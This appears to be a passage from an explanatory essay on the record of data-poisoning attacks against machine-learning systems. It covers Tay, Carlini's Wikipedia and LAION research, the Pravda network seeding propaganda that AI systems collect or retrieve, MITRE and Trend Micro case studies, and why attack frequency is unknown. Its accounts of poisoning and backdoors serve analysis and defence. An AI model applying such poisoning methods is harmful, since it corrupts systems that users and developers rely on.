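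In a 2026 memorandum, Hershkovitz calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and offers four main cases. Only Tay, which dates from ten years earlier, involved the public poisoning a deployed system through conversation. The second case is research by Carlini and colleagues on Wikipedia and LAION, which was not a real attack. The third is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that places propaganda on the open web and in Wikipedia, where AI developers may later collect it or AI systems may retrieve it. The fourth is a 2018 study of models that recommend doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

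MITRE's catalogue does not fill the gap. By July 2026 its case studies were numbered up to 68, but many of these are exercises in which researchers attacked a system to test it. Trend Micro, a security company, contributed a case study about poisoning a model stored in a cloud container. The attacker in that case goes through the hosting infrastructure and doesn't need to query the model.

### Why nobody knows how often it happens

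Cinà and colleagues cite industry surveys in which poisoning was the largest concern about deploying machine learning, but a company can worry about poisoning without ever having found any. Cinà and colleagues also write that attackers already use poisoning in practice, but their first example is the chatbot Tay.

The attacks on public record are likely to be the clumsy ones, or those by attackers who wanted attention. Tay's failure was obvious because its posts were public and offensive, whereas a backdoor or a poisoned face template may cause no visible trouble. Asking companies how many attacks they have found would help, but it would still miss the most successful ones, which go undetected.

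Outsiders who notice something wrong usually can't tell whether the system learned the behavior, because companies that run chatbots or photo services like Face++ seldom publish how their systems update. Autocomplete is unusual because anyone can inspect its output and the companies that manipulate it advertise openly.

Even there, we don't know how many attempts failed. The 383,000 manipulated suggestions could have come from 400,000 attempts or from 40 million, and people whose fake searches had no effect had no reason to report them. The 0.48% figure is the share of Google's suggestions that someone had manipulated, not an attacker's chance of success. Similarly, the lack of a documented attack on a system such as a self-updating fraud detector could mean that such attacks fail, that nobody has tried one, or that the bank hasn't noticed.
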